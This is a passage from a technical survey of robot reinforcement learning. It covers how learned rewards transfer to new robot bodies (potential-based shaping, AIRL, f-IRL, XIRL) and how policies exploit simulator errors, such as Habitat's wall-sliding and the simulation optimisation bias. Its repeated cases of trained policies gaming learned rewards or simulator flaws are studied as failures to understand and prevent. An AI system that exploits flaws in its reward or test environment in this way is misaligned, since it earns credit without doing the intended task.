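γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. With γ = 1, a robot that goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ receives an extra (Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), which is just Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). The middle state cancels. If every attempt ends in a state with a potential of zero, every route from s₀ gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. The same holds for γ below 1.

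Designers sometimes add such a term because it can speed up learning. But it causes a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because an expert behaves the same way with or without it.

### How the old body gets into the reward

Shaping is safe as long as the computer works out Φ(s′) from the state that the robot actually reaches. But many learned rewards are functions of the current state and the action only. They can include shaping only by storing a prediction of where each action leads:

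r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

Here T is the old body's *dynamics*, the rule that gives the next state, T(s, a), when that body takes action a in state s. On a new body with different dynamics, the prediction is wrong.

In a small example with γ = 1, the robot makes one choice. On the old body, action a leads to state x and action b leads to state y. The attempt then ends with a true reward of 1 at x or 2 at y. Let Φ be 3 at y and 0 everywhere else. The stored reward for the first step is 0 for action a and 3 for action b. The stored final reward is 1 at x and 2 − 3 = −1 at y. Now suppose that on a second body a leads to y and b leads to x, perhaps because a motor is mounted the other way round.

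| | Old body, action a (to x) | Old body, action b (to y) | New body, action a (to y) | New body, action b (to x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reward for the action | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stored final reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Stored total | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| True total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On the old body the stored totals equal the true ones, so no test there could reveal a fault. On the new body, a policy trained with the stored reward games it by choosing b and collecting 4, although a is better.

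A reward that also takes the next state as an input could avoid this error, but action a never led to y on the old body, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward for that step. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward for an impossible step can take any value without affecting the fit, and that when an action has several possible outcomes, only its average reward matters. For example, if a gripper holds on to an object half of the time, adding 1 to the reward for a successful grasp and subtracting 1 for a drop leaves the average unchanged. With a better gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, the same change raises the average reward by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which overstates the value of grasping.

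### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to forbid the learned reward from depending on actions or next states, so that it cannot encode T(s, a). *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proves that, under certain conditions, such a reward equals the true one plus a constant and therefore has the same best policy under any dynamics. Conversely, it proves that when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

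The first result needs three assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the expert's best policy on the old body exactly.
- The old body's dynamics link all the states together. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from some third state, and links can form chains.

If the linking condition fails, a robot can game the learned reward. For example, a reward learned from a walker that must change feet at every step could include a bonus of 1 for standing on the left foot and a penalty of 1 for standing on the right. With γ = 1, these cancel over every two steps whatever the walker does, so demonstrations can't rule them out. But a robot that can balance on one foot could use the same reward to collect the bonus forever by standing on its left foot. According to Fu and colleagues, the linking condition holds if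 the robot can remain in each state and get from any state to any other.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy. The walking rewards in the previous sections penalise torque and jerky commands, which depend on the action. A state-only reward can't represent a preference for gentle movement unless the state includes these quantities. A new robot trained on such a reward may not move gently, even if the expert did so to protect its gearbox.

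Even a constant error in the learned reward can change which behaviour is best when a fall ends the attempt. Suppose walking truly earns 0.5 per step, but the learned reward is too low by 1 everywhere. Each step then earns −0.5, so a robot that receives nothing after a fall does best by falling immediately. In the theorem, the constant also applies after the fall, but training programs commonly stop adding up rewards when the robot falls.

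### The ant with disabled legs

Fu and colleagues turned the idea into a method called AIRL, for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner trains to make its steps look like the expert's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

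and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner would take that action. The function h is there to absorb any shaping. After training, the designer discards h and keeps g as the reward. Without this split, f ends up measuring how good each action is for the expert's own body, which amounts to a reward for copying the expert.

The first tests of the method used small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was still optimal after the dynamics changed. The version that could depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour.

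Two harder tests followed. The first changed the environment by moving a wall in a maze that a point had to find its way through. The second changed the robot's body within one simulator. The expert was a four-legged robot, the "ant", and the new robot was the same ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. The table gives average true scores over five runs, or the outcome in words. GAN-GCL is an older inverse method that evaluates whole attempts instead of single steps. GAIL is an imitation method that produces a policy but no reusable reward, so its policy was transferred instead.

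| Method | What the reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | Headed for the old, blocked route | Did not move forward |
| AIRL | State only | Reached the goal | 130.3 |
| GAIL | No reward moved | −29.9 | −58.8 |

With the state-only reward, the disabled ant learned to turn round and crawl with its two hind legs, a gait that the expert never demonstrated. This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer a goal to a body that needs different movements. But the ant scored only 41% of the 315.5 achieved by an ant trained on the true reward. The GAN-GCL results are weak evidence about transfer, because that method did badly even on the original tasks.

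Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, could not match AIRL's published score of 130.3 on the disabled ant, so they copied that score into their comparison. (They also gave the transferred GAIL policy's score as −29.9, which is the maze figure. The ant figure is −58.8, and the policy failed either way.) In their tests, AIRL also failed to learn to run on the ordinary ant, with an average return below zero compared with about 5,900 for the expert. They had paired AIRL with a different learning algorithm from the original one, which may partly explain why their results were worse.

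Ni and colleagues' own method, f-IRL, adjusts a state-only reward until a policy trained on it visits states in the same proportions as the expert. On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and an older method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, scored 145.5, which are 45% and 46% of the score with the true reward. When they used the learned rewards to train new policies on the ordinary ant, the two methods reached 82% and 79% of the expert's return. The set-ups differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that the change of body lowered performance more than the imperfect learning did. With more demonstrations, f-IRL scored 232.5 on the disabled ant, but this is the best single run, not an average.

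*OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) repeated the tests and added an ant whose legs were twice as long. Its method, also called OPIRL, is a relative of AIRL that learns from stored experience.

| Source of the reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with doubled legs | Ant with shortened front legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
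| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

AIRL failed all three tests. Hoshino and colleagues describe OPIRL's results on the ants as near-optimal, which is fair for the shortened legs (85% of the score with the true reward) but not for the doubled legs (37%). The doubled-leg result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,434.5. Lengthening all four legs did more damage than removing most of two, possibly because longer legs carry the ant's body at heights it never reached in the demonstrations, where the learned reward is little more than a guess.

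### Rewards that have forgotten what bad behaviour looks like

The learned reward can also depend on the policies it was trained against. In methods like AIRL and GAIL, the reward comes from a discriminator trained against a policy that improves throughout training. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) showed that by the end of training, the discriminator can no longer recognise the clumsy behaviour of the early policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, GAIL's final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor running than to good running. This matters for reuse because a new robot's policy also starts out clumsy.

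They then changed gravity, which alters the environment but not the body, and trained new policies on each learned reward. After every update they checked whether the learned and true returns had moved in the same direction. For a state-only AIRL reward, the two agreed in 57% of updates on the ant, 56% on a one-legged hopper, 61% on a two-legged walker and 29% on HalfCheetah, where 50% would be expected by chance. When the learned return rises and the true one falls, the policy is gaming the reward as formally defined in the first section.

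Luo and colleagues instead propose averaging the outputs of discriminators saved throughout training, and hiding from them any information that would help predict the next state. The resulting reward's agreement with the true reward was between 91% and 94%. The amount of information hidden needs careful tuning, because hiding too little leaves the old dynamics in the reward and hiding too much removes useful information. One rival method, a version of GAIL, was also meant to reduce the forgetting, by training its discriminator on stored behaviour from all the earlier policies. It agreed with the true reward more often than ordinary GAIL did on three of the four simulated robots, but never in more than 75% of updates. Luo and colleagues took the AIRL reward from the final discriminator alone, so some of their method's advantage over AIRL may come from saving old discriminators, which AIRL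 could also do.

### Demonstrations from more than one body

In the example with two actions, a single demonstration on the second body would have exposed the bad reward, because an expert there chooses a while the stored reward predicts b. Demonstrations under different dynamics therefore remove ambiguity that would remain after any number of demonstrations on one body.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier proofs that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to infer a transferable reward. They introduce a method for choosing where to ask for the next demonstration, and prove a bound on how much true reward a policy loses under new dynamics when it trains on the inferred reward. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number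 of demonstrations. The other part is a bias from aspects of the reward that matter under the new dynamics but that none of the training dynamics reveal, so more demonstrations under the same dynamics can't reduce it.

They tested the method in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained ten dynamics, either evenly different from one another or a mixture of similar and very different ones. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst loss over 1,000 sets of dynamics not used in training.

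| Method | Worst loss × 100, evenly different set | Worst loss × 100, mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's actions from one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer a reward from all ten in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward, choosing the most informative dynamics each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Inferring a reward from one set of dynamics did worse than copying the expert, so the usual argument for moving a reward instead of a policy did not hold in that case. Inferring a reward did better only when the demonstrations were varied. Some of the most informative cases were mazes where the expert could not reach any goal and wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach.

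This theory fits robots only partly. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert behaves almost optimally in every world and that all the worlds have the same states and actions, but two real robots may have different joints. Bora's humanoid, for example, turned its twisting waist to the limit. Demonstrations from a robot without such a waist contain no evidence about the angle at which to hold it, so the inferred reward would leave that angle unspecified, just as the hand-written one did.

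### Measuring progress from video

One way to reuse a reward on a robot with different joints is to calculate it from camera images of the task. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained a network on videos of several bodies doing the same task, without labels for the bodies or their actions. The network turns each image into a list of 32 numbers, called an *embedding*. Images from the same stage of the task are meant to have similar embeddings.

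Training works by going from one video to another and back. The computer picks frame t in one video, finds the closest match in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that one back in the first. If it arrives at frame μ, the error is (μ − t)². Keeping this error small requires the network to pick up on what the videos share, such as how many objects are already in place, and to ignore the shape of the body. The reward is then

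r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image, g is the average embedding of the videos' last frames, and κ is a scaling constant. The reward rises as the scene comes to resemble a finished task.

The main test was a flat simulated world in which a robot had to sweep three pieces of debris into a zone. There were four bodies: a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round one with two gripping arms. The long stick could sweep up everything at once, while the gripper often fetched one piece at a time and took more than twice as long on average. Zakka and colleagues trained the reward on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies and used it to train a policy for the fourth, leaving out each body in turn. The new bodies learned the task, and learned it faster than with three other kinds of learned reward. In some cases they also learned faster than with the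 true reward, which arrives only at the end of an attempt and so gives little guidance along the way.

A second test used videos of real people pushing an object to train a simulated Sawyer robot arm. The arm again learned faster with the reward learned from them than with the task's own reward or an earlier method that needed people to pair up video frames by hand.

This is the most direct evidence that a learned reward can work on a body absent from the demonstrations. But the tasks were simple, and Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a physical robot. The four shapes sweeping debris across a plane are also much more alike than a quadruped and a humanoid.

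Another limit is that all the videos show successful attempts, so the network is never trained on failures, even though a robot fails constantly while learning. In one example from Zakka and colleagues, an arm bumped into a drawer instead of opening it and still received partial reward for approaching it. They count this as an advantage because it guides the arm towards the drawer. But a new body might also produce images that resemble success when the task has not been completed, for instance by blocking the camera's view of the debris. Policies do exploit such errors in the larger visual reward models developed since, as a later section describes.

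### Using a learned reward as a hint

Potential-based shaping also offers a safer way to reuse a learned reward. Instead of training the new robot on it directly, the designer can use it as the potential and keep a simple task reward as the goal:

r(s, a, s′) = r_task(s, a, s′) + λ(γ r_learned(s′) − r_learned(s)),

where λ sets the strength of the hint. Ni and colleagues used this formula to help a simulated point explore a room. The far corner was worth 1, and two easier corners were worth 0.1 each. Without the hint the point always settled for an easy corner, and with it the point could do better. The room and the point's dynamics stayed the same, so this was not a test of transfer.

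On any body, however, even a badly wrong learned reward can't change which policy is best, as long as the potential is zero once an attempt has ended. The computer calculates the hint from the states that the new robot actually reaches, without using predictions from the old body. A wrong learned reward can still slow training down or steer it towards a poor policy where training gets stuck. The designer also needs a task reward that is correct on the new robot, such as one based on a sensor that confirms the debris is in the zone.

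## How do policies exploit errors in a physics simulator?

A training algorithm compares policies only by their return in simulation. If an error in the simulated physics raises that return, the algorithm favours policies that trigger the error, just as it favours policies that walk well. The evidence on this comes from moving policies between a simulator and hardware, or between two settings of one simulator, without changing the robot's body.

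### A map of one simulator's errors

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured a simulator's errors across a robot's whole range of gaits. The robot had four legs and eight motors, each swinging back and forth in a sine wave. Only two numbers set the gait, so they could try 5,500 pairs of values on the physical robot and 5,500 in simulation. They scored each gait by the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

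The simulated scores had four main peaks, but the real ones seemed to have only one that mattered. In one corner of the map, the simulated robot travelled far while the real one did very badly. Searches that used only the simulator ended with gaits that covered 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm in reality, averaged over ten runs. Many gaits, however, covered more than 900 mm in both simulation and reality, and looked alike in both.

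To see why the search did not settle on one of those, write a policy's simulated return as

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π),

where e is the simulator's error for that policy. A search for the largest J_sim favours a large e as much as a large J_real. Suppose that 1,000 gaits would all really cover 1 m, and that the simulator's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gait that looks best will appear to cover about 1.32 m, and the extra 32 cm is all error. A search over more gaits would find a larger one.

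In real simulators, errors cluster around a few physical effects, including contact with the ground. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that early simulators treated this contact as a spring and a damper, which lets feet sink into the floor. Stiffer springs reduce the sinking but slow the simulation down, so newer simulators mostly use rigid contact. Mouret and colleagues blamed much of their own gap between simulation and reality on slipping feet and on unstable gaits, where a small error grows quickly.

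Motors are another source of error, since real ones lag and draw limited current. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) warn in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that leaving these limits out of a simulator encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) names motor behaviour and communication delays as the main reasons policies fail to transfer.

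### The simulation optimisation bias

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) shows that optimisation produces over-optimistic scores even when a simulator's errors are as often pessimistic as optimistic.

Let ξ stand for one version of the simulator, that is, one list of masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on. The designer chooses a probability distribution from which to draw versions. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of its network, and let J(θ, ξ) be the policy's expected return in version ξ. The designer would like to maximise the average over all possible versions,

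J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)],

where E means the average over random draws of ξ. Nobody can run infinitely many versions, so training uses n of them and maximises

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) × [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

The *simulation optimisation bias* is the difference between the best score that training finds, averaged over different draws of the n versions, and the best score that is really achievable:

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

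Muratore and colleagues derive the inequality from Jensen's inequality, but a direct argument also works. The truly best policy, θ*, is one of the candidates, so for any draw of n versions, the highest score is at least the score of θ*. Averaged over draws, the score of θ* is exactly J(θ*), so the average highest score is at least J(θ*). It is strictly higher whenever, in some draws, another policy beats θ* on those particular versions.

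Their example is a catapult. A person sits in it, on Mars with probability 0.3 or on Venus with probability 0.7, and will be shot straight up. The person can choose only how far to extend the spring, θ, and wants the lowest flight. The height is

h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg),

where k is the spring's stiffness, x its pre-extension, m the mass and g gravity. With m = 1 kg, the other values are:

| | g (m/s²) | k (N/m) | x (m) |
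|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3.71 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Venus | 8.87 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

Setting θ equal to x keeps the person on the ground, but x differs between the planets. The best compromise is θ = 1.245 m, which gives an average height of 30.1 m. The return is the negative of the height, so the best true return is −30.1.

Now suppose the person chooses θ using a simulator that has sampled only one planet. If that planet is Venus, the best setting is 1.5 m and the simulator predicts a height of zero. On Mars, the same setting produces a flight of 135 m. The table extends this to more samples. Muratore and colleagues calculated the bias for 30 samples, and the other figures follow from their formula.

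| Planets sampled | Average height predicted by simulator | Average height in reality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 63.8 m | 30.1 m |
| 2 | 15.7 m | 45.5 m | 14.4 m |
| 30 | 29.2 m | about 31 m | 0.9 m |

The bias is the difference between the prediction and the best achievable height, 30.1 m. The difference between the prediction and the person's actual result is larger, because the chosen setting is also worse than the best one. With one sample, the simulator predicts 0 m and the person flies 63.8 m on average.

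Each simulated planet in this example is perfectly accurate, and the error comes only from having too few of them. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows as the number of simulated versions, n, increases, so a designer can shrink it by training on more.

### Stopping when the bias is small enough

How many versions are enough? Muratore and colleagues answer with an algorithm called SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment). It estimates the *optimality gap*, which is the return that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy:

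G(θ) = max J − J(θ).

The algorithm works in rounds.

1. Draw a set of simulator versions, five in the first round, and train a *candidate* policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set, and continue training a copy of the candidate on it to get a *reference* policy. Do this 20 times, with new versions each time.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the versions that the reference trained on, with identical starting positions and sensor noise. Record how much more return the reference collects. If it collects less, try the other references on that version, and if none of them beats the candidate, record zero.
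4. Average these differences to get Ḡ. Then resample them 1,000 times with replacement, average each resample, and take the 5th percentile of those averages, Q. The upper confidence bound on the gap is 2Ḡ − Q. If Ḡ were 40 and Q were 34, for example, the bound would be 46.
5. If the bound is below a threshold β, stop and keep the candidate. Otherwise start another round with more versions.

The comparison deliberately favours the references, which were trained on the same simulator versions used in the test. If they gain little from that training, the candidate did not depend much on the versions it was trained on. The true gap then lies below the bound with roughly 95% probability.

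Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two physical machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They set β to 50 for the Ball-Balancer, where training stopped at a bound of 46.42, and to 60 for the Cart-Pole, where it stopped at 55.14. For comparison, the reward is at most 1 per time step, and a simulated attempt lasts 2,000 steps on the Ball-Balancer and 2,500 on the Cart-Pole.

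Each policy was run on hardware 40 times on the Ball-Balancer and 10 times on the Cart-Pole, with no further training. Policies trained with an ordinary learning algorithm on one simulator, using the manufacturer's values, had solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded on hardware in only 2 attempts on the Ball-Balancer and none on the Cart-Pole. SPOTA's policies mostly transferred, as did those of EPOpt, an older method that also trains on varied simulators and concentrates on the worst cases.

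EPOpt also succeeded, and it has no comparable stopping rule, so the hardware trials are good evidence for varying the simulator but little evidence about whether the bound adds anything. Nobody showed that the failed policies were exploiting an error. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the Ball-Balancer policy failed because of the value for viscous friction, but this could simply mean that the policy could not control a plate with different friction, which would be a capability failure by the definitions in the first section.

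SPOTA also takes a lot of computation. Each round trains 21 policies, and with these settings only a fifth of the simulated experience is used to train the policy that the designer keeps. The bound can also be too low if training finds weak references, because the candidate looks better when compared with them.

Its main limit is that it assumes the real machine is one of the versions the designer's distribution could produce. In the catapult example, a person who sampled only Mars and Venus would learn nothing about Jupiter, however many samples they took. All the policies did worse on the physical Cart-Pole than in simulation, and Muratore and colleagues blame effects their simulator left out, such as wear on a plastic gear. More samples can't help with these effects, because they are missing from every sample.

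### Virtual robots that slid along walls

Habitat, a widely used simulator for indoor navigation, had the same error in every version. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether the policy that does best in Habitat also does best on a physical robot.

Kadian and colleagues used a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot, with a camera and a laser scanner that tracked its position. At each step, the policy could move the robot forward 25 cm, turn it 30 degrees left or right, or stop. It received the goal's distance and direction, and succeeded if it stopped the robot within 20 cm of the goal. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three different layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator so they could run the same trips in the real room and in simulation.

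The nine policies came from three kinds of visual input (colour images, measured depth, and depth estimated from colour images), each with three training settings. Each policy made three sets of five trips in each layout, for a total of 405 trips in simulation and 405 in reality. The real trips took about 40 hours.

To compare the two sets of results, they used the ordinary correlation coefficient. If sᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, rᵢ its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ the averages over all nine policies, then

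SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

SRCC stands for Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. A value of 1 means real scores increase linearly with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means simulated scores don't help predict real ones.

With the settings from a public 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Almost every policy succeeded nearly all the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.603 for SPL, a measure that gives more credit for successes with shorter routes. When the policies were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality.

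Kadian and colleagues traced part of the problem to collisions. When a virtual robot drove into a wall at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the wall, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured the length of such a step as a straight line, even if that line passed through the obstacle, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible route. The real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it when it touches something, instead of letting it slide.

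The researchers then tried each combination of sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning both off gave the best match. The coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5.

These changes applied only to the test. Kadian and colleagues did not retrain the policies or run the robot again, so the higher coefficient shows only that the simulator predicted the robot's performance better. They also chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room they used to report the improvement. With only nine points, some of the improvement may be luck, and other settings might work better for another room or robot. But the case for turning sliding off does not depend on the correlation, because the physical robot can't slide.

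Their published scores also allow a comparison between the three policies trained with sliding and the six trained without it. The table gives average SPL. The "other buildings" are scans of homes and offices, which the researchers used only in simulation.

| Training | Real laboratory | Simulated laboratory, sliding on | Simulated laboratory, sliding off | Other buildings, sliding on | Other buildings, sliding off |
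|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

In Kadian and colleagues' real laboratory, policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average than the others, although the paper says that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on a real robot. Their scores in simulation had been too high by twice as much as those of the other policies. The effect of sliding was clearer in the other buildings, where switching it off cut these policies' score by 44%, compared with 27% for policies trained without it. The two groups also trained with different amounts of random movement error, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.

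### An exploit that also helped training

Sliding was still affecting published results five years later. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studied a related task in which the robot receives a photograph taken at the goal instead of the goal's coordinates. The FGPrompt method had reached 92% success with a small network trained only by reinforcement learning. DEBiT, a much larger system whose vision network had first learned to judge the relative position of two camera views, reached 94%. The small difference suggested that this extra training was unnecessary.

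Monaci and colleagues checked the published code and found that FGPrompt used Habitat's default setting, which leaves sliding on. Most other projects whose code they checked had turned it off. The team retrained both designs under identical conditions, entirely in simulation.

| Training and test | FGPrompt's design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
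| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then further trained and tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |

Without sliding, FGPrompt's design lost more than half of its success rate, and DEBiT lost about a tenth. So the extra stage did matter, but the simulator's error had hidden this.

Surprisingly, the third row shows that when sliding was off at test time, FGPrompt's design did better if it had trained with sliding (54.6%) than without it (31.7%). Monaci and colleagues think that a policy that can't slide early in training keeps getting stuck, so it rarely gets close enough to a goal to learn to recognise when it has arrived. In support of this, they found that the vision network from the policy trained with sliding estimated relative position more accurately. DEBiT had already learned that skill separately, and training with sliding only made its results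 worse.

Kadian and colleagues' results with colour images fit this explanation. The policy trained with sliding had an SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained without it. An unrealistic simulator can be useful early in training, as long as the designer corrects it before training ends and tests the policy in the corrected version. But even after further training, the policy that began with sliding mostly performed worse than results in the original setting had suggested.

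### Predicting which behaviours will transfer

While Kadian and colleagues found and fixed an error, Mouret and colleagues proposed the *transferability approach*, a way to avoid errors without knowing what they are. It uses a few tests on the robot to learn where the simulator is wrong, then steers the search away from those places.

A gait's *disparity* is the difference between the path the robot follows in simulation and the path it follows in reality. Measuring this requires the physical robot, so the method measures it for about ten gaits and predicts the rest. The prediction uses three facts about the simulated run: how far the robot travelled, the average height of its body, and the direction it faced at the end. A new gait's predicted disparity is an average of the measured ones, weighted towards gaits with similar simulated runs.

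The search then has two goals, a long distance in simulation and a low predicted disparity between simulation and reality. It keeps 40 gaits at a time and improves them over 200 rounds. Every 20 rounds, the researchers test on the robot the gait that differs most from the others and add the result to the predictor. At the end, they choose the fastest gait whose predicted disparity is low enough.

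This works because it can be easier to predict that the simulator will be wrong than to predict what will really happen. For example, some simulated robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. Predicting the real motion correctly would require a better model of contact, but the predictor only has to learn that gaits with a high average body height don't transfer.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the four-legged robot walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality with the transferability approach, compared with 1.29 m and 0.41 m when gaits were optimised in simulation alone. The approach also outperformed both searching directly on the robot and adjusting the best simulated gait with a few real trials. However, it did not find the best gait, which covers about 1.5 m in reality. The simulator may model that gait inaccurately, and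 the approach avoids such gaits whether the simulator overestimates or underestimates their performance.

Ten trials were enough for a robot with two adjustable numbers and many good gaits. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later applied the approach to a small humanoid, DARwIn-OP, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. A modern neural network policy has many thousands of weights, and three summary facts about its behaviour could easily miss an exploit, such as a foot that briefly sinks into the floor. The predictor can also be wrong, and a search that favours low predicted disparity may then exploit its errors, much as the body-design search in an earlier section exploited errors in its value function.

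### What domain randomisation prevents

Most work on walking robots today relies on domain randomisation instead. Nick Jakobi proposed a precursor in the 1990s, which masked the badly modelled parts of a simulation with noise so that evolved controllers could not depend on them.

Randomisation works against exploits that increase return in only some versions of the simulator. If a trick gains 5 units of return in one version out of ten, where friction is very low, and loses 1 in each of the other nine, its average effect is (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, so training discards it. A trick that gains 5 in all ten versions has an average effect of +5, so training keeps it. Sliding was a trick of the second kind. Adding random errors to the virtual robot's movements would not have removed it, because the robot could slide no matter how noisy its movements were.

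*Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) first trained a backflip policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 in a simulator that treated the robot as a single rigid body. This structure left out the fact that a real robot is harder to spin when its legs are stretched out. Because of this error, the policy completed the flip in simulation, but the physical robot did not spin enough and landed on its back. After further training in a fuller model, the robot completed 9 of 10 flips.

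Randomising the single body's mass and inertia would have trained the policy on some robots that were easier to spin and some that were harder, but none that became harder to spin during a flip. A policy trained on a wide enough range might have learned to jump with spare power anyway, so randomisation can sometimes compensate for a missing effect by accident. But the designer can't rely on this or know in advance how wide the range must be.

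According to Bao and colleagues, designers still choose the width of the range largely by rule of thumb. Ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot, they report, while ranges that are too wide can make the task unlearnable or the policy overcautious. The catapult example shows the drawback of caution. The setting that is best on average produces a flight of 11 m on Venus and 75 m on Mars, although a person who knew the planet could have stayed on the ground. Some policies reduce this drawback by inferring the physical conditions from recent observations and adjusting to them.

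There is also evidence that variation helps even when the designer models it badly. For each of the three kinds of visual input in the Habitat study, a policy trained with the full amount of random movement error did better on the real robot than one trained with half (e.g. 0.74 against 0.59 for measured depth). But simulated tests predicted real results best without this error, so Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model was unrealistic. The best settings for training may therefore not be the best for testing.

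The alternative is to make the simulator more accurate. Bjelonic and colleagues hung each robot in the air, moved its legs for 20 to 60 seconds and recorded the joint angles. They then searched for the simulator settings that best reproduced the recording. A robot with 12 joints required 49 settings, with four for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and angle offset) and one delay for the whole robot.

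A test on the quadruped ANYmal compared policies from three simulators, none of which randomised the robot's dynamics. With the policy from the simulator that had no motor model, the robot could not walk forward, and a safety crane had to catch it within about three seconds. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, the robot walked at about 0.85 m/s with the policy from the fitted simulator and with the policy from the third simulator, whose motor model was a neural network that had needed more data.

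This is good evidence that accurate motor models can replace randomised dynamics for walking. It does not show that fitting is better than randomisation, because the study did not include a policy trained on the unfitted simulator with randomised dynamics. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that such a policy would need very wide randomisation ranges, especially for fast steps. They still randomised ground friction and pushes to the body. Bao and colleagues recommend combining fitting and randomisation, since a better-fitted simulator needs narrower ranges.

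Fitting also can't correct for effects that the simulator leaves out. When Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run, it reached about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because the simulator did not model the battery's 32-ampere limit. The same problem arises when the simulator is a neural network. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found it in one trained on recordings that contained no falls.

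## What happens when the simulator or the reward is itself a learned model?

The objects a robot handles are harder to simulate than the robot itself. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives bags of gravel and T-shirts as examples. One alternative to a hand-written simulator is a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings of a robot to predict the camera images that will follow each action. Designers often also replace the hand-written reward with a *reward model*, which scores camera images against a written instruction.

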